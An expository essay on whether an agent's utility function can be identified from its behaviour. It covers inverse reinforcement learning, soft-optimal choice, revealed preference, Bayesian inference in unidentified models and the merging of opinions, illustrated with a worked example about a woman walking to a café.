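# Can an agent's utility function be identified from its behaviour?

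## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

An agent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent's choices maximise that number, exactly or approximately. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Nobody can observe a utility function directly, so economists, biologists and AI researchers try to infer it from behaviour such as purchases, routes, foraging trips or moves in a game. The identification problem is whether behaviour contains enough information for that inference.

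Even ordinary behaviour can fit more than one motive. A woman who walks from her house to a café most afternoons may want the coffee and put up with the walk, or she may enjoy the walk and care nothing for the coffee. Either motive could lead her to make the same trip equally often. An observer could learn to predict her afternoons as well as anyone could and still not know which motive she has.

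Suppose an observer has an unlimited amount of one specified kind of data about an agent's behaviour, and knows the rule by which the agent turns its utility function into choices. Does only one utility function fit the data? If several fit, which are they, and would they lead to different decisions when used for the observer's purpose?

A single choice reveals little about an agent's utilities. In an example from Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014), somebody with an appointment can walk or take a bus. Walking means arriving a little late, with a utility of −1. The bus arrives early in light traffic (utility 1) and very late in heavy traffic (utility −2). If the traveller thinks heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the expected utility of the bus is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −0.5. This is higher than −1, so a traveller who maximises expected utility takes the bus. A bystander who sees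 the traveller board learns only that the average utility of the two bus outcomes is higher than the utility of walking. Utilities of −2 for heavy traffic, 1 for light traffic and −1 for walking satisfy that condition, but so do 0, 10 and 4, and infinitely many other combinations. If the bystander has misjudged how likely the traveller thinks heavy traffic is, even the inequality may be wrong.

### A small task with two explanations

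Most of the theory concerns sequences of choices, where an action's value depends partly on the situation it leads to. The walk to the café illustrates all the parts of such a problem.

The woman is always in one of two *states*, at home or at the café. At home she has two *actions*, to stay in or to set out. If she stays in, she remains at home. If she sets out, she reaches the café with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 rain sends her back home. At the café her only action is to drink her coffee and go home, which always succeeds. The probabilities of these outcomes are the *transition probabilities*. The *discount factor*, γ, is the present worth of one unit of utility received at the next step. Here it is 0.5, which is low for a real person but keeps the sums short. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up the *environment*.

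Her *reward function* r(s,a) gives the utility she gains at one step by taking action a in state s. Her *return* is the discounted sum of these rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and is her utility function over whole histories. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Computer scientists call an environment together with a reward function a Markov decision process.

Here are two reward functions she might have:

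| State and action | Coffee-lover | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| At home: stay in | 0 | 0 |
| At home: set out | −1 | 1 |
| At the café: drink up and go home | 5 | 0 |

The coffee-lover dislikes the walk. She gets −1 when she sets out and has an 80 per cent chance of a coffee worth 5 one step later, so the trip is worth −1 + (0.5 × 0.8 × 5) = 1 to her on average. The walker gets 1 as soon as she sets out. The coffee-lover's trip turns out to be worth 1.5 in dry weather and −1 in rain, while the walker's is worth 1 either way. But the agent has to decide before she knows whether it will rain, and at that point the trip is worth the same under either reward function.

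### How the agent chooses

To go from rewards to behaviour, the observer needs a model of the agent. In the simplest model the agent is optimal. Write V(s) for the expected return of being in state s and acting well from then on, and Q(s,a) for the expected return of taking action a there first:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

where T(s'|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s', and the sum runs over all possible next states. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q. For the coffee-lover and the walker alike, setting out has a Q of about 1.43 and staying in about 0.71. Both would set out every time they were at home.

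Real people are less regular than that. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal agent typically has a single best action in each state, whereas the policies researchers estimate from data nearly always mix several. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a *soft-optimal* agent, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so takes better actions more often but not always. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is larger the more evenly the agent spreads its choices.

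The choice rule follows in two lines. In state s the agent picks probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)Q(s,a) − λ Σ q(a) log q(a), subject to their adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero makes log q(a) equal to Q(s,a)/λ plus a constant, and after scaling the probabilities to sum to 1 the result is the softmax formula:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ)

The value of a state is then V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which takes the place of the plain maximum.

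With λ = 1, solving these equations for the café task gives V(home) ≈ 2.06. Staying in is worth half of that, 1.03. Setting out is worth 1 plus 0.3 times V(home), or 1.62, since the woman will be back at home after one or two steps. When she is at home, the formula gives the probability that she sets out as exp(1.62) / (exp(1.62) + exp(1.03)), or about 0.64. This probability is the same for the coffee-lover and the walker because their two reward functions lead to identical equations for V(home). With λ = 0.5 both would set out about 80 per cent of the time, and as λ shrinks towards zero both approach the optimal agent, who always sets out.

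Economists who study *dynamic discrete choice* (sequences of choices among a few options) reach the same formula from a different assumption. They usually suppose that the agent takes the best action every time, but that passing moods and circumstances the observer cannot see add a random amount to the worth of each option. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if these hidden amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with a spread that matches λ, the agent's choice probabilities are exactly the softmax probabilities. No record of states and actions could distinguish the two explanations, so we can't tell from the 64 per cent whether the woman is a little random or has a good reason every time.

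### When data identify a utility function

Data of a given kind *identify* a utility function if no other function gives those data the same probability. Two functions are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible observation of that kind the same probability. The *identified set* contains all the functions that remain compatible with unlimited data of that kind. Identification therefore depends on the kind of data and on the model of the agent. A utility function that cannot be identified from choices in one environment may be identifiable from other data.

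Taken literally, the definition is too strict to be very useful, because adding 10 to every reward in the table would not change what the woman does. Writers therefore usually ask whether data identify a reward function "up to a constant". The coffee-lover's and the walker's reward functions differ by more than a constant, but one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, which moves reward between an action and the state it leads to.

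An attempt to infer utility can go wrong in three ways, which call for different remedies. One is a shortage of data, which more observation of the same kind solves completely. Ten observations of the woman at home will probably include six or seven walks, but the sampling error is about 15 percentage points, and an observer could easily mistake her for someone who tosses a coin. After a thousand observations the error is about 1.5 points. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the point more generally in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If a soft-optimal agent can get from any state to any other, then over a long enough record it takes every action in every state many times, and an observer can recover both its policy and the transition probabilities by counting.

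More data does not help when the candidate reward functions are observationally equivalent. A million afternoons of observation would fix the 64 per cent to several decimal places but would not distinguish the coffee-lover from the walker, because the task has three unknown rewards and the behaviour supplies only one number. Cao and colleagues therefore separate estimating the policy from actions and inferring the reward from the policy, and ask what the observer could conclude if the policy were known perfectly. If the agent is optimal, the observer learns which action is best but not by how much. A reward function that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Soft-optimal agents reveal more, because how often they choose an action depends on how much better it is, but the café task shows that this is still not enough to identify the reward.

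The remaining failure is a wrong model of how the agent chooses. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with mis-specified models, describe a person who travels to a café that has closed. An observer who assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that the person wanted a walk. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. In these cases, if the observer had been right about the agent's beliefs, the data might well have distinguished between the candidate preferences.

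Steinhardt and Evans also work through a numerical example. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. The effort has a utility of −1, finishing brings an unknown reward R, and finishing later is very slightly worse than finishing sooner. A fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice, who cares about it, leaves it to the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans fitted a model in which she is optimal apart from some random noise. After six days of waiting, this model assigned nearly all the probability to her not caring about the task. A second model, which never assigned as much probability to that conclusion, allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience under which people keep putting off what they had planned to do. More data can therefore make inferences from the wrong model worse for a while, since each day of waiting strengthened the false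 conclusion.

Checking a model's predictions may not reveal the error either. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days for the sake of something important on day 100. A model on which the person likes boring jobs will be right 99 per cent of the time, as the same essay points out. A more accurate model of the person's goal can score lower if it gets a few small details wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that models of human behaviour will almost always be misspecified, because a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would require solving much of psychology. They therefore focus on how much a slightly wrong model can distort the inferred reward. Inference is harder, and raises further difficulties, when the observer does not know the agent's *planner* (the procedure, rational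 or not, that turns a reward function into a policy) and has to infer it along with the reward.

### Why the policy is not always enough

An observer who wants only to copy the agent in the same surroundings does not need its utility function. An imitator who sets out 64 per cent of the time fully reproduces the woman's behaviour at home. Machine-learning researchers call this *imitation learning*. It uses pairs of states and actions and does not assume that the actions were good. Skalse and Abate grant that even when an imitator infers a reward function as an intermediate step, it hardly matters whether that function is the true one, so long as the imitation improves.

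The difference between the coffee-lover and the walker begins to matter when circumstances change. Suppose road works close the last street before the café, so that every trip now ends back at home. The rewards stay the same and only the transition probabilities change. An optimal coffee-lover stops going, while an optimal walker carries on. If they are soft-optimal, with λ = 1, the old policy's 64 per cent rate of setting out is wrong for both. The coffee-lover's rate falls to 27 per cent, and the walker's rises to 73 per cent because she loses nothing by a failed trip and gets home sooner to start the next one.

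Economists know this as Lucas's critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the decision rules of people and firms are their best responses to the conditions they face, so a change in government policy will change those rules. A model fitted to the old rules will then forecast badly. Cao and colleagues conclude that, in inverse reinforcement learning, a reward function that fits the observed policy is enough for imitation, but prediction in a new setting may require the specific rewards that the agent faces. An observer who chose the walker's rewards because they fitted perfectly would badly mispredict what a coffee-lover would do if the street closed.

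Rawat and Rust give a practical example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that past data offer almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and computed how the market would settle under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The claim that citizens would be better off relies on the utility function both to predict what people will do and to measure how much they will like the result. It is only as reliable as the assumptions that let the researchers recover those preferences.

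An observer may also want to do better than the agent. People take poor routes and fly helicopters imperfectly, and a policy copied from them repeats their mistakes. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* is one of many works that try to estimate what demonstrators want in order to construct better policies for the same task. Inferring a reward function also spares engineers from writing one by hand, which is hard even for wiping a table. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers inferred travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and reported that the quality of recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent. Any reward function that ranks the available routes correctly is good enough for recommending them, even if it doesn't match what travellers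 care about.

Acting on an agent's behalf requires more than predicting what she will do. A coffee machine would give the coffee-lover a cup worth 5 without the walk, but would give the walker nothing. A lift to the café would spare the coffee-lover a walk she values at −1, but the walker would lose the only part of the trip she enjoys. A helper who had watched the woman for years, and could predict what she would do every afternoon, would have no grounds for choosing between the two presents. Steinhardt and Evans are concerned with a much larger version of this problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed that AI systems learn human values by inverse reinforcement learning, and the systems they have in mind would eventually be far more powerful than any person and act on a far wider scale.

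Sometimes researchers want to know an agent's utility function for its own sake. Kang gives the example of a health economist who might want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit when they choose treatments, and teaching slides from McGill University (2024) list bee foraging and birdsong. In such cases, a reward function that merely reproduces the behaviour would not answer the researcher's question.

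### From consumer demand to inverse reinforcement learning

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what consumers buy, without first assuming a utility function that nobody could measure. If a shopper chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, the choice *reveals* that she prefers it. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if the preferences revealed by a finite list of purchases contain no cycles of a certain kind, some well-behaved utility function accounts for the whole list. His theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that it is the only one. Critics of revealed preference also argued that an observer seldom knows which alternatives the shopper passed over, and that her tastes may change between purchases.

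In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller, the part of a machine that steers it towards its target, could work out the cost function the controller minimises. He considered only quadratic costs, in which the penalty grows with the square of the error. In the 1970s economists began studying related questions about choices over time, and by the late 1980s they had statistical methods for estimating preferences from sequences of decisions.

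In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) brought the question into machine learning, where it became known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. The problem is to infer a reward function from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. According to Cao and colleagues, Russell already saw that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

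Two years later Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and called the size of that set "degeneracy". Because their algorithms had to return one answer, they added a rule of thumb, which was to pick the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This makes the computation well defined and fast. But an optimal agent behaves the same way whether its best action is slightly or vastly better than the next best, so the observed behaviour doesn't support the preference for wide margins, which comes from the algorithms' designers.

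## Why uncertainty about utility remains after predictions have converged

Ng and Russell's algorithms pick one reward function, but a Bayesian observer can keep every candidate and give each a *prior* probability before he sees any behaviour. He then multiplies each prior by the candidate's *likelihood*, which is the probability that the candidate assigns to the behaviour he has seen, and rescales the results to add up to 1 to get *posterior* probabilities. Observationally equivalent utility functions have equal likelihoods whatever the agent does, so observing the agent never changes their probabilities relative to each other. The observer's forecasts can therefore become as accurate as possible while he remains unsure what the agent wants.

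### Three candidates and a hundred choices

In the café task with λ = 0.5, the coffee-lover (utility function U1) and the walker (U2) each set out about 80 per cent of the time when they are at home, which we round to exactly 0.8. A third candidate, U3, describes a woman who gets no utility from coffee and only 0.14 from the walk. Setting out and staying in are worth the same to her, so she sets out half the time. An observer who knows λ starts with priors of 0.3 for U1, 0.2 for U2 and 0.5 for U3. He predicts that the woman he is observing will set out at the first opportunity with probability (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65.

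Suppose she does set out. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0.24, 0.16 and 0.25, and dividing by their sum gives 0.37, 0.25 and 0.38. U1 and U2 have both gained at the expense of U3, and by the same factor, so U1 is still one and a half times as probable as U2. If she had stayed in, both would have lost by the same factor. Here is what happens if she goes on to set out 80 per cent of the time:

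| Trips observed | U1 | U2 | U3 | Forecast of a trip | Uncertainty about utility (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.49 |
| 8 in 10 choices | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 1.40 |
| 16 in 20 choices | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| 80 in 100 choices | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.000000004 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The full record of a hundred choices is about 235 million times as probable under U1 or U2 as under U3 (0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰ / 0.5¹⁰⁰). That nearly rules out U3, and the forecast has settled at 0.8. Because U1 and U2 assign the same probabilities to these choices, the odds between them are still 3 to 2 and would be the same after a million more.

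The last column gives the entropy of the observer's probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At the start, the observer had one bit of uncertainty about whether the woman's rate of setting out was 0.8 or 0.5. The question of coffee or walking came up only if the rate was 0.8, so it contributed half of its 0.97 bits. By the end he knows the rate, so the 0.97 bits count in full, and no further choice of this kind will reduce them. The next choice also remains uncertain, by 0.72 bits, because the woman is partly random, and even someone who knew her utility function perfectly could not forecast it better.

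The argument does not depend on these numbers. For any data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(U1|D) / P(U2|D) = [P(U1) / P(U2)] × [P(D|U1) / P(D|U2)]

If U1 and U2 are observationally equivalent, the last fraction is 1 for every D that could occur. So if we sort the candidates into classes of equivalent functions, data can move probability from one class to another but never between members of the same class. The forecast of an action A depends only on the classes:

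P(A|D) = Σ P(C|D) P(A|C)

where the sum runs over the classes C, and P(A|C) is the probability that every member of C gives to A in the situation at hand. Once one class holds nearly all the probability, the forecast has converged. How the members of that class share the probability has no effect on it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise such classes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They model a source of data as a function that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would eventually see. Two reward functions belong to the same class if they produce the same output.

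The 3 to 2 odds may still be reasonable, perhaps because the observer based his priors on a survey of café customers. But watching the woman's afternoons has given him no further evidence on the question of coffee or walking, and another observer who began with odds of 1 to 9 would still have those odds.

### Bayesian inference in unidentified models

Statisticians have argued for decades about how much this matters. Gustafson, in *Concluding Thoughts*, quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley as saying that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". Lindley was right in the sense that the observer's posterior probabilities in the café example are well defined, and the observer never had to impose an extra assumption. But the Bayesian approach does not make the motive identifiable. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote Joseph Kadane's statement that identification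 is a property of the likelihood function and is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else.

*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) states that a Bayesian analysis of an unidentified model is always possible if the prior is *proper*, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1. For some quantities, however, the prior and posterior distributions are identical, so the data are uninformative about them. In the café example, U3 could be split between two women who both set out half the time, one for the coffee and one for the walk, with priors of 0.3 and 0.2. Given that the woman is one of these two, the probability that she goes for the coffee is 0.6 at the start and remains 0.6 after any record.

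Poirier warns that an improper prior may not yield a valid posterior. For example, an observer might try to be neutral by treating every value of a cup of coffee, however large, as equally likely. Infinitely many combinations of rewards for coffee and walking fit the woman's behaviour equally well, so the posterior would also be flat over an infinite range and could not be scaled to total 1.

Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives an example from bargaining. A player who rejects unfair offers may resent unfairness or be protecting a reputation. In Clifton's model, only the sum of these two motives affects which offers the player accepts. Two hypotheses with the same sum therefore keep their prior probabilities after any number of games, even though they can call for different offers in a game where reputation doesn't matter.

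In the original café example, though, the probability of U1 doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6. As Lindley noted, data will usually shift the overall distribution of an unidentified quantity, even though they don't change its *conditional* distribution given the quantities they do inform. The probability changed because the observer learned that the woman sets out 80 per cent of the time, and he already believed that women who do so are more often coffee-lovers than walkers, but he learned nothing about whether that belief is true.

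Such a shift can take the observer further from the truth. Suppose the woman is the walker, who gets nothing from coffee. The coffee-lover values a cup at 5 and the other two candidates value it at 0, so the observer's average estimate is 1.5 at the start. After a hundred choices it is 3. His forecasts have improved, but his estimate of how much she likes coffee is now twice as far from the true value, with no prospect of correction. *On the Efficacy of Bayesian Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (1997) makes the general point that an estimate of an unidentified parameter can be worse after the data than before, even as the sample grows.

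This is a problem for the suggestion in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) that identification be treated as a matter of degree, measured by how far the posterior lies from the prior. By that measure, the observer has learned a good deal about coffee. It would be safer to ask how much his conclusion would change if he had started with different odds between U1 and U2.

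The same pattern appears when the candidates form a continuous range. With the reward for staying in fixed at zero, the woman's choices reveal one number, the reward for the walk plus 0.4 times the reward for the coffee, where 0.4 is the discount factor times the chance of reaching the café. Every pair of rewards on the line where this sum equals 1 fits the data perfectly. With unlimited data, the posterior probability concentrates on that line, and the prior determines how it is distributed along it.

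*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives a large-sample approximation for models like this, where the data identify a finite list of numbers that only narrow down the parameters of interest. With plenty of data, Bayesian and frequentist statisticians report nearly the same range of plausible values in ordinary models, but different ranges in these. A frequentist 95 per cent confidence set must contain the true value in 95 per cent of samples, wherever in the identified set that value lies, so it extends beyond the estimated identified set to allow for sampling error. The usual Bayesian set contains the most probable values, up to 95 per cent of the posterior, and leaves out parts of the estimated identified set. For example, a Bayesian observer who thinks it unlikely that anyone values a coffee at 20 will exclude that reward,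 although it fits the woman's behaviour exactly as well as the rewards he keeps.

Sometimes data only set bounds, as the traveller's choice of the bus did. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* covers a class of such problems. As the sample grows, the posterior density vanishes exponentially fast at any fixed distance outside the identified region. If the region has an interior, the density there stays above a positive constant.

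### When forecasts merge

So far the observer has had three candidates, one of them correct. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that forecasts converge much more generally. Let P and Q be two probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. The theorem requires Q to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If both are updated on the same observations, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to Q. Forecasts that converge in this way are said to *merge*.

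Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, point out that Q can stand for the process that generates the data and P for an observer's beliefs about it, in which case the observer's predictions eventually become accurate. They also show that absolute continuity is nearly necessary. If P gives every finite record a positive probability and merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. The theorem also requires both distributions to be countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Pomatto and colleagues construct opinions that break this rule, satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, and never merge, even though they were compatible at the start.

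The café observer meets the conditions. He gives the true pattern of behaviour a prior probability of one half, so he gives every event at least half its true probability. He therefore gives zero probability only to events whose true probability is zero.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people who spread their belief over all possible rates of heads and watch a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts out expecting 11 per cent heads and the other 89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. For events that depend on the whole infinite future, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign is still 0.23, down from 0.99. Strictly, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to this coin, because a person who spreads belief smoothly over all possible rates gives probability zero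 to any exact rate, including 0.65. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does guarantee that the two will merge. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996) shows that conditions weaker than absolute continuity are enough if people want to forecast only the near future.

Bayesians have used results like these to answer the complaint that prior probabilities are subjective. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018) describes their reply that people with sufficiently similar priors reach consensus when they share a growing stream of evidence, so the initial subjectivity matters only for a while. This reply works for forecasts but not for utility functions, because the theorem concerns only events in the record. The record will show whether she sets out on at least seven of the next ten occasions, but not whether she goes for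 the coffee.

Two observers both give U3 a prior of one half. One divides the rest between U1 and U2 in the ratio 3 to 2, the other in the ratio 1 to 9. Their forecasts are identical from the first afternoon onwards, so they agree in the theorem's sense. Yet after a hundred choices, one thinks the woman is probably a coffee-lover and the other is 90 per cent sure that she isn't. They will keep these opinions for as long as they watch her. Similarly, players who learn to predict one another's moves may never learn one another's payoffs.

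Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, proves a version of the merging result without some of the original's limitations. If two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the infinite future, either events will discredit at least one of them or their forecasts will converge. However, a forecaster who is wrong about someone's motives may never be discredited. The two observers of the café, for example, issue the same forecasts, so events cannot discredit one without discrediting the other.

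### Utility functions that are almost equivalent

A slight change in the utilities is enough to break exact equivalence. If the walker enjoyed her walks a little less, U2 might predict that she sets out with probability 0.79, and a long enough record would then distinguish U2 from U1. Statisticians call it *weak identification* when the data distinguish the candidates, but very slowly.

We can calculate how slowly. If U1 is correct, each choice adds on average

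0.8 ln(0.8/0.79) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.21) ≈ 0.000305

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of U1. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so an observer who starts from even odds needs about 9,800 choices to reach them on average. (Starting from 3 to 2, he would need about 8,500.) Separating U1 from U3, which predicts 0.5, takes 16. Luck also plays a large part when the predictions are so close. Even after 9,800 choices there is roughly one chance in nine that the record favours U2. The number of choices needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so if U2 predicted 0.799 the observer would have to watch for about 960,000.

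In practice, then, weak identification can look very much like none. *Discussion on identifiability and Bayesian inference* (2022) goes further and doubts that any strict definition of identification is useful to a Bayesian, because everything is slightly identified under a proper prior and nothing is completely identified by finite data. It recommends measuring how much the prior affects each conclusion. This is good advice for someone with a hundred observations, who cannot tell a gap of 0.01 from no gap at all. But the strict definition determines whether it is worth collecting more, since more observations can reveal a gap of 0.01, while an observer facing no gap needs another kind of evidence.

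An observer who cares only about forecasts has little reason to keep observing in either case. If he wrongly settles on the U2 that predicts 0.79, his forecasts will be off by one percentage point. He may never notice this error, even if he is badly wrong about whether the woman would like a coffee.

### Recovering a utility function from finitely many choices

A utility function is identified if it is the only one that fits an unlimited record, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Even then, estimates from larger and larger finite records need not approach it. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows this with a simple counterexample involving choices between gambles, where an experimenter decides which options to offer.

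An agent has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for three outcomes and ranks gambles by expected utility. Utilities of 0.567, 0.577 and 0.587 lead to exactly the same choices, because only the unit and the zero of the scale have changed. An analyst could report these figures after 100 choices, and 0.576, 0.577 and 0.578 after 1,000. Both estimates fit every choice the agent has made or will make, and both meet the requirement that the squares of the three utilities add up to 1, apart from rounding. But the estimates are approaching 0.577 for all three outcomes, which is the utility function of an agent who is indifferent between them.

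A better convention for the scale avoids this. For gambles over money, Chambers and colleagues set the utility of the smallest payoff at 0 and that of the largest at 1. They also assume that the agent never prefers a gamble that pays less in every circumstance. Under these conditions, if the estimated preferences approach the agent's true preferences, the estimated utilities approach the true utilities. If the agent maximises expected utility, the analyst can recover both its attitude to risk and its beliefs about how likely each circumstance is.

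The estimated preferences may still not approach the true ones. An infinite record would identify the true ranking, because two continuous preference rankings are the same if they agree on every pair drawn from a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every possible option. But an analyst only ever has a series of finite records, each compatible with many rankings. Chambers and colleagues prove that a suitable series of experiments will lead to the true ranking if the analyst considers only continuous rankings on which more money is never worse. This result relies heavily on knowing in advance that people like money, and an observer of the café has no such knowledge about walks.

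Their results also hold when the agent sometimes chooses the worse option. The probability of a mistake can vary almost arbitrarily from one pair to another, as long as the better option's chance of being chosen stays above one half by some fixed margin. The analyst picks the utility function that agrees with the largest number of choices, and under some regularity conditions this estimate converges to the truth. But the guaranteed rate of convergence can be slow. In one setting, where utility can't change too abruptly, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)) for n choices among bundles of d goods. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many choices with two goods and 1,024 times as many with five. These are worst-case figures, and an analyst might do much better, but they show that a utility function may take a lot of data to estimate accurately even when it can be identified.

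### Whether a hidden difference is a real difference

Someone might object that the problem isn't real, because if no data can distinguish U1 from U2, they don't differ, and an observer who predicts perfectly knows all there is to know. Economists in Samuelson's tradition may find this view attractive, since they can regard a utility function as a convenient summary of choices.

The objection is correct for two reward functions that differ only by a constant, since it would be odd to insist that one of them is what the woman really wants. But so far "no data" has meant only no data from ordinary afternoons. If the last street before the café were closed, then with λ = 0.5 the coffee-lover would set out about 12 per cent of the time and the walker about 88 per cent. Seeing her set out once would then change the odds from 3 to 2 for the coffee to nearly 5 to 1 for the walk.

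Skalse and colleagues define equivalence relative to a source of data. The objection holds only if U1 and U2 agree under every source, and the observer has shown only that they agree under the one he used. The difference between them also exists before anybody looks for it, because the woman would react in one way or the other if the street closed tomorrow, even if it never does.

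## Which utility functions produce the same behaviour

How many utility functions fit an agent's behaviour depends on the kinds of choice the agent faces. Choices whose outcomes are certain narrow them down least. For example, a customer at the café might take coffee whenever there is any, tea when the coffee has run out, and water only when there is nothing else. Utilities of 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for water would explain her choices, but so would 100, 2 and −50. Any three numbers in the same order would fit, so her choices show only how she ranks the drinks.

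Choices between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, reveal how far apart the outcomes are in utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person maximises the expected value of some utility function if her preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries, and her preferences never run in a circle. If she ranks one lottery between two others, she finds it as good as some mixture of those two. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when each comes with the same chance of getting some third prize instead.

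An observer can use the condition about mixtures to measure utilities. He offers the customer a choice between a cup of tea and a ticket that wins coffee with probability p and water otherwise, and varies p until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens at p = 0.6. Then u(tea) = 0.6 u(coffee) + 0.4 u(water). If he sets coffee at 1 and water at 0, tea is 0.6. If he sets coffee at 100 and water at 20, tea is 68. Multiplying the first set of numbers by 80 and adding 20 gives the second. He can choose any numbers for coffee and water, provided coffee's is higher, and her choices then determine the utility of anything she ranks between them.

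A change from u to au + b, with a greater than zero, is a *positive affine transformation*. It multiplies the expected utility of every lottery by a and adds b, so it cannot change which lottery has the highest expected utility. Skalse and colleagues note that these are the only transformations that leave preferences among lotteries unchanged. Squaring the utilities of coffee, tea and water, for instance, changes them from 1, 0.6 and 0 to 1, 0.36 and 0. The ranking of the drinks stays the same, but a customer with the new utilities would give up her tea for an even chance of coffee or water, and the original customer would not. The original customer's choices among lotteries fix the ratios between differences in utility. On either of the observer's scales, the step from tea up to coffee is two-thirds of the step from water up to tea.

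### Whether utility has a real zero and a real unit

Someone may still ask whether the customer's utility from coffee is really 1 or 100. Jeremy Bentham and many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. On that view, a cup of tea gives her a definite amount, and there is a natural zero at which she feels neither pleasure nor displeasure, but her choices don't show where it is. Other evidence might, as it did for temperature. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ by an affine transformation, and an ordinary thermometer gives no reason to prefer either zero, but physicists used a different kind of evidence to find that temperature has an absolute zero.

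Economists who treat utility as a summary of choice think there is no answer to whether u or 80u + 20 is the agent's real utility function, just as there is no answer to whether a hill's height is really 100 metres or 328 feet. Their case is stronger here than for the coffee-lover and the walker, because those two women would act differently if the street closed, while no choice among lotteries in any environment could distinguish u from 80u + 20.

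But some questions need a unit or a zero, and choices are not the only possible evidence for answering them. If two customers want the last cup of coffee, their choices among drinks do not show who would enjoy it more, because we could multiply either person's utilities by ten without contradicting anything she has done. Someone who believes in amounts of pleasure could look instead at what the two customers report feeling. The figure of 0.6 would still be a poor guide to those amounts, because a customer's choices reflect both how much she likes each drink and how cautious she is. A customer who gets half as much pleasure from tea as from coffee, but dislikes taking chances, might also settle on 0.6. An observer who has only choices should therefore treat the zero and the unit as his own conventions, whatever he thinks utility is.

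If we doubled all the rewards of the soft-optimal woman in the café task, she would set out more often. Halving λ would have exactly the same effect, so her sequential behaviour fixes only the ratio of her rewards to λ, not their scale. An observer who doesn't know λ cannot distinguish strong wants and a lot of randomness from weak wants and a little.

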